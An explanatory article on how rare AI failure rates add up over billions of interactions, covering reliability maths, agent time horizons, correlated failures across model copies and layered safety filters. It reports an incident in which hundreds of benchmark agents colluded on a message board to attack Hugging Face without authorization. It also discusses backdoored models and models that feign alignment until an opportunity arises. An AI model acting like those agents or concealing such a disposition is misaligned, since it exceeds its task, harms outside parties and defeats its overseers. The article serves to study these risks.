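# How rare AI failures add up across billions of interactions

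## What is a failure rate per interaction, and how many interactions are there?

Reliability engineering studies how often systems fail and what the consequences are. It measures failure as a rate, such as failures per flight hour or per thousand demands on a safety valve. The same measure applies to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It also applies to agents, programs in which a model works through a task by itself, running code and calling other software. A model's failure rate is the probability that it fails each time someone uses it.

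Very small failure rates matter when a model gives a very large number of replies. Suppose a model gives a disastrous answer once in a billion replies, and its developer tests it on 10,000 replies before release. The chance that the test finds a disastrous answer is about one in 100,000, and the test would very probably find none even if the model failed a thousand times as often. If the developer then puts the same model into a service that gives a billion replies a day, it will give a disastrous answer about once a day.

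### Rates, exposure and nines

An *interaction* is one unit of use in which a model can fail. It may be one reply, one action by an agent, such as a command, or a whole agent run from instruction to finished task. The *failure rate* is the probability that one interaction, drawn from actual use, produces a specified failure. *Exposure* is the number of interactions in which failures can occur, though engineers who work on aircraft or reactors usually count hours of operation instead. Multiplying the failure rate by exposure gives the *expected count*, which is the average number of failures. For example, if one reply in a billion fails and a model produces a billion replies a day, the expected count is one failure a day, though some days will have none and others will have two or three.

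Engineers often express reliability in *nines*. A system that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three nines, and each additional nine divides the failure rate by ten. A model that fails once in a billion replies therefore has nine nines.

| Reliability | Failure rate per reply | Expected count in a test of 10,000 replies | Expected count at a billion replies a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three nines | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 million a day |
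| Six nines | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1,000 a day |
| Nine nines | 1 in 1 billion | 0.00001 | 1 a day |
| Twelve nines | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.00000001 | 1 in 2.7 years |

A test of 10,000 replies can easily distinguish the first row from the other three, but it can hardly distinguish those three from one another, even though their failures range from a thousand a day to one every few years.

### Where the argument comes from

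For most software, a few failures a day among a billion uses would be excellent, but not if they are *catastrophic failures*, which are so harmful that even one is unacceptable. Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), an early treatment of such failures in AI safety, gives the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Ordinary machine learning handles these failures badly because it improves average performance, which such a rare mistake barely affects.

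In Christiano's model, an agent works through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, an oracle (in the simplest case a human quality analyst) can review any transcript and mark it catastrophic. During operation there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript means the agent has failed. Christiano therefore scored a learning method separately on its probability of catastrophic failure and on the reward it earns if no catastrophe occurs, so that good average performance cannot offset a catastrophe. He suggested searching for situations in which the agent would behave catastrophically and training it on them before it encountered them in operation. An exhaustive search takes exponentially long, and he thought the obvious shortcut, training a second system to do the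 searching, had serious problems and would not work alone.

On the podcast episode AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), the researcher Daniel Ziegler argued that a deployed system has to be right every time, or very nearly. Careful oversight, such as running the system many times over or consulting many people, costs too much to apply to everything it does. He thought near-perfect reliability was necessary because a very intelligent system with almost any influence on the world could, if it tried, cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a small number of actions, even without billions of interactions.

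*Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a 2025 post by the AI company Anthropic, points out that evaluations might cover thousands of examples of a model's behavior, while the deployed model might process billions of queries every day. In the post's example, a jailbreak, which is a way of phrasing a request so that the model gives help it should refuse, appears ineffective after thousands of test attempts but works in deployment on roughly the millionth attempt. Anthropic raised the problem to introduce a method for forecasting the rates of such rare behaviors from small samples.

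In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to agents, which can delete a production database or make an irreversible financial transaction. They write that with more than a billion people running agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures. Like Anthropic, they use a hypothetical catastrophic rate. Neither group measured how often a deployed model causes a catastrophe.

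Dependence on AI makes its failures more harmful. People rarely give up a useful technology once they have built on it, and an error that was a nuisance in the first year can do real damage when a hospital, a bank or another AI system relies on the output.

### Two sources of chance

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The outcome of an interaction therefore depends on both which input happens to arrive and which output the model happens to sample.

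Yang and colleagues isolate the chance in the output. They fix an input *x* and define an indicator Φ(*y*), which equals 1 if the output *y* is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The quantity they want is

μ(*x*) = the average of Φ(*y*) over outputs *y* sampled from the model, given *x*.

The *elicitation probability* is the probability that one fixed query produces the failure. Nobody can compute it by listing every possible output, because there are too many. GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^47 different outputs of ten tokens.

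The failure rate in actual use also averages over inputs. If *D*(*x*) is the share of interactions in which input *x* arrives, then

failure rate = Σ *D*(*x*) · μ(*x*), summed over all inputs *x*.

Two models can have the same average failure rate but fail in very different ways. Suppose one model always fails on one input in a billion and never on any other, while a second has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on any given input. Both have nine nines of reliability, and testing them on a billion randomly drawn messages would not tell them apart. But anyone who discovers the first model's trigger can cause the failure at will, and if the trigger spreads online, the failure rate rises quickly. The second model has no special trigger, so a user who asks an ordinary question runs the same risk as everyone else.

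This is also why a successful attack on a model is weak evidence of its failure rate. Red teamers, the people or programs that attack a model to expose its weaknesses, look for inputs with a high elicitation probability. As Yang and colleagues note, finding such an input does not establish how often the failure occurs. That also depends on how often the input turns up.

### What a rate has to specify

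A failure rate of "one in a billion" has no meaning until someone defines failure, which is harder than it sounds. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent issuing a combination of tool calls that deletes important data. A person or another model has to decide which data were important. Christiano wanted the oracle to mark a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were ones it could fairly be expected to handle. A reader commenting on *Learning with catastrophes* explained that if the oracle looks only at outcomes, no agent can be safe, because some environment will produce the bad outcome whatever the agent does. If a car with no chance to brake kills a pedestrian, that is a failure by outcome but possibly not by decision, so the two definitions can give different failure rates for the same driving record.

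The choice of unit can change a rate just as much. If an agent fails catastrophically in one action out of a billion, and a typical run takes a thousand actions, then it fails in about one run in a million. Its reliability is nine nines per action but six nines per run. Companies face the same difficulty with their usage statistics. In *OpenAI* (2026), an interview with ChatGPT's consumer product lead Adam Fry, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked whether 20 prompts back and forth in one conversation count as one search query or 20.

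A failure rate also depends on the *usage distribution*, the mix of inputs and circumstances in which a model is actually used. More than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health care, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). If a failure that can only happen in those messages, such as advice to swallow a lethal dose, occurs once in a billion messages of all kinds, and health care makes up 5% of them, it occurs once in 50 million health care messages. A hospital that deploys the same model to answer patients' questions should expect a rate close to one in 50 million.

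The mix of uses also changes over time. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 47% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans concerned work in June 2024, and 27% a year later. If a model failed once in 100 million work messages and once in a billion others (invented rates), this shift alone would lower its overall failure rate by about a third, from 5.3 to 3.5 per billion messages. The expected number of failures would still rise from 2.4 to 9.1 a day, because total traffic grew almost sixfold that year.

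### How many interactions there are

The most reliable public count of messages comes from the same study, most of whose authors worked at OpenAI and had access to its records. People sent ChatGPT an average of 2,627 million messages a day in the week ending 26 June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. These totals are exact, whereas the split between work and other messages was estimated by automatically classifying a sample. The totals cover the Free, Plus and Pro plans but not the plans for businesses and schools. Since each message normally gets a reply, a failure that occurs in one in a billion replies would have been expected 2.6 times a day on those three plans.

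More recent figures mostly count users rather than messages. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, when Chatterji and colleagues put its traffic at 18 billion messages a week. Fry told Kantrowitz that it had 1.2 billion weekly users by early November 2026. A Bloomberg report of 2 December 2026 put the number just above 1.2 billion, including more than 100 million who pay, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

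The number of messages doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the number of users, because messages per user change over time. People who had been on ChatGPT for six months sent 50% more messages a day than when they signed up, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). That finding covers accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026 and excludes anyone who sent nothing in the first 28 days. Hundreds of millions of newcomers may well pull the average down, and user numbers alone don't show which effect is larger.

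Even the user numbers don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence*, from July 2026, claims more than one billion active users, a total that CTV News reported includes all of the company's interfaces, among them its programming agent Codex. Google reported a billion users of its Gemini app in August 2026, and Meta reported more than a billion users of its assistant in autumn 2025. Both are monthly counts, and *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, warns against comparing them directly with OpenAI's weekly ones.

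Even less public data is available for agents. In an undated statement from 2026, when ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said its APIs processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 21.6 trillion a day. Other companies' software uses these APIs to call OpenAI's models. The number of interactions depends on their length, and would be 21.6 billion a day if each used a thousand tokens, or 21.6 million if each were an agent run of a million tokens.

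According to the same statement, Codex had more than 2 million weekly users. The billion people that Yang and colleagues describe running agents at once is therefore a projection, about 500 times that figure, though Codex is a single product and its use was growing fast. Inside OpenAI, the change has already happened. The company says agent work through Codex accounts for 99.8% of the tokens its own staff generate in a week. In a workplace like that, a count of chat messages would miss nearly all of the exposure. The number of weekly users would not measure it either, since one person can start many runs and each run can take thousands of actions.

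## How do small failure probabilities accumulate?

Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of failing in every interaction, and no interaction affects another. It gets through one interaction safely with probability 1 − *p*, through two with probability (1 − *p*)^2, and through *N* with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. Whatever remains is the probability that it fails at least once:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

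When *p* is very small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*, which gives a simpler version:

P(at least one failure) ≈ 1 − exp(−*Np*)

The expected number of failures is the failure probability *p* times the number of interactions *N*, and the chance of at least one failure depends only on this product. A model that fails once in a million interactions and handles a million has the same chance of no failures as one that fails once in a trillion and handles a trillion. When the expected number is well below 1, the probability of at least one failure is roughly equal to it, so an expected number of 0.01 means a 1% chance. The probability is 63% when the expected number is 1 and 95% when it is 3.

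The table gives the probability of at least one failure.

| Failure rate *p* | 1 million interactions | 1 billion interactions | 1 trillion interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 63% | virtually certain | virtually certain |
| 10^-7 | 9.5% | virtually certain | virtually certain |
| 10^-8 | 1% | 99.995% | virtually certain |
| 10^-9 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | virtually certain |
| 10^-10 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | virtually certain |
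| 10^-11 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 99.995% |
| 10^-12 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 10^-13 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 10^-14 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 10^-15 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |

In June 2025, ChatGPT's consumer plans handled a billion messages about every nine hours. At that pace, they would handle a trillion in just over a year. With a failure rate of 10^-10 per message, a service of that size would probably have no failures in its first nine hours but would almost certainly have at least one in its first year.

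A developer can also start from the risk it is willing to accept and work back to the failure rate. If the chance of any failure in *N* interactions must not exceed *q*, then

*p* = −ln(1 − *q*) / *N*

A model that handles a billion interactions a day handles 365 billion a year. To keep the chance of any failure that year to 1%, its failure rate per interaction can be no higher than about 2.75 × 10^-14, or one failure in 36 trillion interactions. For a 50% chance of a failure-free year, the rate could be 69 times higher, at 1.9 × 10^-12. Keeping the chance of any failure to 1% over ten years instead of one would require a rate ten times lower, about 2.75 × 10^-15.

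All of these probabilities depend on failures being independent. If copies of a model tend to fail together, the expected number of failures is still *Np*, but the chance of no failures is higher than the table shows.

### When a few queries carry most of the risk

Some queries are far more likely than others to produce a failure. If query *i* has elicitation probability *p_i*, the expected number of failures is the sum of all the *p_i*, which equals *N* times their average, however unevenly the risk is spread.

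The probability of at least one failure becomes

1 − (1 − *p*_1)(1 − *p*_2)…(1 − *p_N*) ≈ 1 − exp(−*N* × average *p_i*)

The approximation works as long as every *p_i* is small, but it breaks down if some queries fail nearly every time. Suppose exactly one of each day's billion queries always fails and the others never do. The average failure probability is one in a billion and the expected count is one failure a day, but the chance of at least one failure each day is 100%, not the 63% given by the approximation.

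Here is an example, with invented rates, of a service that handles a billion queries a day:

| Kind of query | Queries a day | Failure rate | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999,999,000 | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.001 a day |
| Risky | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 a day |

The average failure rate is almost exactly one in a billion, and one query in a million accounts for 99.9% of the risk. Eliminating every failure on ordinary queries would prevent one failure in about three years, whereas a filter that stopped nine in ten of the risky queries would prevent nine every ten days.

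A random sample of 10,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including a risky query. If the developer tested 10,000 risky queries instead, it should see about ten failures, but it would first have to know which queries were risky.

### Accelerated prompt stress testing

Keita Broadwater, an independent researcher, measured how often language models failed on individual prompts and multiplied those rates up into expected numbers of failures. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) adapted a method from engineers, who expose electronic parts to heat, voltage or vibration so that weaknesses show up sooner than in normal use. Broadwater sent the same prompt many times and raised the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token more random.

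The prompts came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark whose risk categories are based on regulations and company policies. Broadwater took five prompts from each of 18 categories, such as fraud, privacy violations and weapons, and gave all 90 to four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. In a conventional test, each model answered every prompt three times at temperature zero. In the stress test, it answered every prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Another model, GPT-4o mini, graded the replies.

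Broadwater then calculated the expected number of failures as *Q* × *p*, where *Q* is the number of queries and *p* is the average failure rate across the 90 prompts. The results for two of the models at temperature zero, per 100,000 queries, depend heavily on what counts as a failure:

| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.25 |
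| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.37 |
| Harmful content, no explicit refusal or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.49 |

Gemma often responded to harmful requests without explicitly refusing them, but it never produced gibberish. GPT-OSS-20B nearly always refused but produced gibberish in 6% of its replies. Gemma did worse under every definition of failure, by a factor of 2.5 to 11. Some of these failures are mild, because a reply that discussed a harmful request in purely ethical or academic terms counted as a failure if it didn't explicitly refuse.

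The counts apply to 100,000 queries like the 90 in the test, all of which touch on a recognized risk. Ordinary traffic would produce far fewer failures. Suppose, for illustration, that one message in 1,000 resembled the test prompts and the rest never failed. Gemma would then produce harmful content about five times in 100,000 messages, instead of 5,361 times.

Broadwater argues that shallow testing hides differences between models, because Gemma and GPT-OSS-20B scored almost the same in the conventional test, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. The number of repetitions alone can't explain the similar scores, because the expected average is the same with three replies per prompt as with 100. Yet the grades from the longer test would give Gemma a score of about 0.88 on the conventional scale, so something else, perhaps the grading, probably differed between the two tests.

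Fewer prompts look perfectly safe when each is tested more times. If a prompt has a 1% chance of eliciting a failure on each attempt, a model will get through three attempts without a failure 97% of the time, but through 100 attempts only 37% of the time. As expected, all four models had fewer failure-free prompts in the longer test.

Raising the temperature was less useful. In a preliminary run on Gemma, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. But in the main comparison, temperature made little difference to three of the models, and GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose. Heating a circuit during testing makes failures appear sooner, but raising a model's temperature did not reliably do that here.

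### Many short interactions and one long task

A model with a 1% failure rate gives, on average, 99 good replies out of 100 separate ones. An agent with a 1% failure rate per step has only a 37% chance of finishing a task that requires 100 successful steps in a row. In both cases, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the failure rate and *N* is the number of replies or steps, but a failed step can ruin the whole task, while a bad reply leaves the other 99 intact. If the agent can notice and repair its mistakes, *p* is the chance that it makes a mistake at a given step and doesn't repair it.

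In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents, treats solving 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each take one. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which METR expects it to succeed 80% of the time. Failure means only that the agent didn't complete the task, for example because its code didn't work, so these figures don't measure how often agents cause catastrophes. An agent could fail half its tasks without doing any harm, or delete someone's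 data while completing a task successfully.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate. In other words, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in the next minute of the task however far it has come, where a minute means a minute of human working time. Its probability of completing a task of length *t* is then

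*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*50)

where *T*50 is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with *T*50 as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under this model, the horizon for any other success rate *q* is ln(*q*)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon 1/69 as long. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten. An agent that completes five-hour tasks half the time should manage tasks of about four minutes at 99% reliability and 26 seconds at 99.9%.

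METR had found that the 50% horizon was doubling every seven months. Ord also calculated that, at that pace, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did, and each further nine of reliability would take another two years. METR (2026) later estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, which would cut the wait to about 2.2 years, plus 1.2 years for each further nine.

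### Does the constant hazard rate fit?

When Ord wrote, the best agent METR had tested was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered the ratio of 0.25 close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant hazard rate much worse. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* that, on METR's original set of tasks, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant hazard rate would have given an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, also fell short of the prediction, with a 50% horizon of 173 minutes and an 80% horizon of 32 minutes, a ratio of 0.18.

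Statistical noise could explain part of the gap. METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the original tasks. Even a 50% horizon of 110 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes under the model, which is above the estimated 27 minutes, though that estimate is also uncertain.

The 80% horizon may be especially unstable for an agent like this. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 METR tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. If an agent's success rate barely changes over that range, a few extra failures on short tasks can change its 80% horizon substantially.

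METR also corrected an error in its curve fitting in March 2026. That month it reported horizons of about 55 and 20 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the original tasks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). These figures raise the ratio from 0.25 to 0.36. The figures for Opus 4.5 date from December 2025, before the correction, so they may exaggerate its gap too.

Ord himself has given up the constant hazard rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used the Weibull distribution, a standard model of failure times:

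*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the time scale and *k* determines how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if *k* = 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for humans was about 0.37.

This makes high reliability much harder to reach. With *k* = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is closer to the result for Opus 4.5. The 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon instead of 1/69. An agent that completes five-hour tasks half the time would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 16 seconds.

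Nobody knows whether that figure is right, because the data come mostly from tasks on which agents fail fairly often. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. METR does not report 99% horizons. Estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks, which don't help with estimating 99% horizons.

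It is also unclear whether an agent's hazard rate really falls during a task. Suppose each task in a test has a constant hazard rate, with a half-life of ten minutes for half the tasks and ten hours for the other half. Most of the early failures will be on the hard tasks. The runs that survive the first hour will nearly all be on the easy ones, so the combined hazard rate falls even though no individual run has become safer. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and METR's data show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

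In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that METR's curves cannot show whether the hazard rate rises, stays constant or falls during a task, because all three can produce the same curve if tasks differ enough in difficulty. Zhao proposes running each task more than once instead. If the hazard rate within each task is constant, completing a two-hour task twice should be as likely as completing a four-hour task once. It should be less likely if the hazard rate falls during a task, and more likely if it rises.

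When Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. In the original data, the evidence suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models. In the revised data, nine of the ten strongest models appeared to have a rising rate when Zhao used all the tasks, but none clearly did when he used only tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes that a four-hour task is like a two-hour task that goes on for another two hours. If longer tasks are harder in other ways, an agent could appear to have a rising hazard rate without becoming more error-prone as it works.

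*The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments that tracked models' errors step by step. Researchers gave the models the knowledge and the plan they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Models that answered without reasoning first made more errors per step once they had already made some. Qwen3, when it reasoned before answering, was still fairly accurate at the hundredth turn. If a model's errors make further errors more likely, a failure rate measured over the first few steps will underestimate the number of errors in a long task.

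## What changes when copies of a model fail together?

Copies of one model often fail together because they have the same weaknesses and usually receive the same updates. Agents that work side by side can also lead one another into errors. Reliability engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several components fail together because of something they share.

Dependence between failures changes how they cluster, but the expected number of failures is still *Np*. This is true even if the interactions either all fail together or all succeed, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages.

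### The same average with a different pattern

Suppose two models each handle a billion interactions. Model A fails independently in each interaction with probability 10^-8. Model B has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes it fail once in a million interactions, and without the flaw it never fails. Its average failure rate is 1% × 10^-6 = 10^-8, the same as model A's.

| Over a billion interactions | Model A: uniform rate | Model B: possible flaw |
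|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 99.995% | 1% |
| Usual number of failures, if there are any | About 10 | About 1,000 |
| Standard deviation of the number of failures | 3.2 | About 100 |

Model B has a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about 1,000, so it averages ten failures but will almost never have ten.

If a single failure would be an irreversible catastrophe, model B is much safer, because it will probably never have one. If the failures are wrong drug doses, model B may be worse, since 1,000 poisonings in a day could overwhelm hospitals that would cope with ten.

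A very weak link between interactions is enough to produce this clustering. If every pair of interactions has correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures is

*Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

For model B, ρ is only about one in a million, far too small to notice by comparing pairs of interactions. But *N* is a billion, so the term in square brackets is about 991. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it rises about 31-fold.

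Clustering also gives the operator a chance to react. One failure proves that model B has the flaw, which raises the estimated risk of failure in the next interaction from one in 100 million to one in a million. At a billion interactions a day, a flawed model B would fail for the first time after about a minute and a half, on average. An operator who recognized the failure and withdrew the model after an hour would see about 42 failures instead of 1,000 over a full day. This works only if the failures are visible and the flaw is active from the start. A flaw that depends on some later event can stay hidden for months.

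### What copies have in common

Copies of a model share the same *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. If a hospital uses 1,000 copies of one model, they all have the same gaps in medical knowledge, whereas 1,000 doctors would each have different gaps.

Copies of a model can fail independently even though they have identical weights. If a model were known to fail in exactly one interaction in 100 million, and its copies received unrelated inputs, their failures would be independent because each copy samples its own output. Failures become dependent when the shared failure rate is uncertain, as with model B, or when something affects many copies at once.

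An update can give every copy of a model the same flaw at once. Suppose a developer replaces its model every month, and one new version in 100 has a serious flaw. The chance of at least one flawed version in a year is 11%, however many people use the service. The developer can limit the damage by first giving each new version a small share of the traffic. If a service handles a billion interactions a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, a flaw with a rate of 10^-6 will cause about ten failures on the first day instead of 1,000. At least one failure is almost certain to occur, so the developer has a good chance of catching the flaw before everyone gets the new version.

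Events outside the service can also affect every copy. A news story can prompt millions of people to ask the same question, and thousands of agents can read the same misleading web page. If a model always fails on an input that makes up one in a billion queries, and a social media craze raises that share to one in 1,000, a service with a billion queries a day goes from one failure a day to a million.

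Agents that communicate can spread failures to each other. If each failing agent causes *r* others to fail on average, and *r* is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *r*) failures. With *r* = 0.9, that is ten. If *r* is 1 or more, the failure can spread until no unaffected agents remain. If the developer measured the failure rate on agents working alone, this spread also raises the expected number of failures above what that rate predicts.

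### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorization.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

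Many of these agents were stuck on tasks that no model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark (198 of 898), but OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, which led some of them to the board.

Agents on the board influenced one another. After one agent reported a breakthrough, the share taking part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20%. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. METR found that the agents recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks but believed it would help the group, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. Agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense on their own. METR suggests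 this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

These numbers do not give a fixed chance that an agent will attack a company. The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of all the agents launched, but over 90% of the established group on the board. An agent with a solvable task and no messages from others might never have attacked anything. According to OpenAI, even agents in the same evaluation could be more likely to take part when their task was harder or their reasoning was longer. In later tests, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT.

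Peer influence may not explain all of the 90%. The agents on the board were a selected group, since they usually had impossible tasks and were already trying to cheat. They were also nearly all the same model, so they might have made similar choices without any messages.

### Misbehavior as a policy

A fixed failure rate per query describes a model that errs at random, but not one whose policy is to behave well in some conditions and badly in others. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) cites an experiment in which a language model had a *backdoor*, meaning that it misbehaved only when its prompt contained a particular trigger. Standard safety training, including training on human feedback and on deliberately difficult prompts, could fail to remove the backdoor. The probability of eliciting the misbehavior from such a model is close to 0 on every prompt without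 the trigger and can be close to 1 on any prompt with it.

The trigger could also be an opportunity rather than a phrase. Dung and Mai discuss the hypothesis that a sufficiently capable AI system might pretend to share human goals, and they say there is tentative evidence for it. Such a system might cooperate through a trillion queries and then misbehave at the first opportunity it judged good enough. Every copy would have the same disposition, so many of them might act when the same opportunity arose.

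Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has such a disposition, and a 50% chance that a suitable opportunity arises while it is in use. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.5%. Dividing that by a trillion queries gives a misleadingly small risk of 5 × 10^-15 per query, because doubling the number of queries would not double the risk unless it also created more opportunities. The 1% measures people's uncertainty about the model, so running the same model repeatedly would not turn it into a frequency.

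Averaging over the usage distribution would still give this model a failure rate. But that rate would hold only while opportunities kept arising equally often, and a model that looked for opportunities could change how often they arose.

### How much do extra safeguards add?

Developers often rely on several safeguards, each of which might stop a failure that the others miss. Suppose a model's output passes through three filters, and each misses 1% of harmful outputs. The chance that all three miss a given harmful output is

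P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did) × P(third misses, given that both did)

Suppose three filters each miss 1% of harmful outputs. If they miss independently, the share that gets past all three is 1% × 1% × 1% = 10^-6, or one in a million. But outputs that get past one filter may also get past the next. If the second filter misses 30% of what got past the first, and the third misses half of what got past both, then 0.15% of harmful outputs get through, 1,500 times as many. If all three miss exactly the same outputs, the second and third filters add nothing and 1% get through.

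Dung and Mai give a more extreme example. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated. In the second case, a single technique with a 1% failure rate would be ten times safer than all ten combined.

Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses, but also found notable differences between them. One of the conditions is that developers may refuse to accept a technique's extra cost or lower performance, which could undermine very different techniques. The comparison was theoretical and did not measure failure rates. Dung and Mai argue that a less reliable technique with different weaknesses can deserve more research than a more reliable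 one that fails in the same situations as the rest.

Reliability engineers often represent shared failures with the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures have a common cause that defeats all the components, while the rest are independent. If each of *n* safeguards misses with probability *Q*, the chance that all of them miss is approximately

β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]^*n*

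The table applies this formula to filters that each miss 1% of harmful outputs.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Two filters | Three filters | Four filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Even a small β soon limits how much extra filters help. When β is 10%, the third filter barely helps and the fourth achieves practically nothing. For three filters to let through no more than about two harmful outputs in a million, β must be 0.01% or less. A developer would usually do better to reduce β, for example by building the filters from different data and methods, than to add another filter of the same kind.

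The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes a shared cause defeats either all the safeguards or only one. If the cause often defeats two of three, the formula overestimates the chance that all three fail. More detailed models allow for partial failures but require more data.

### Programs written separately

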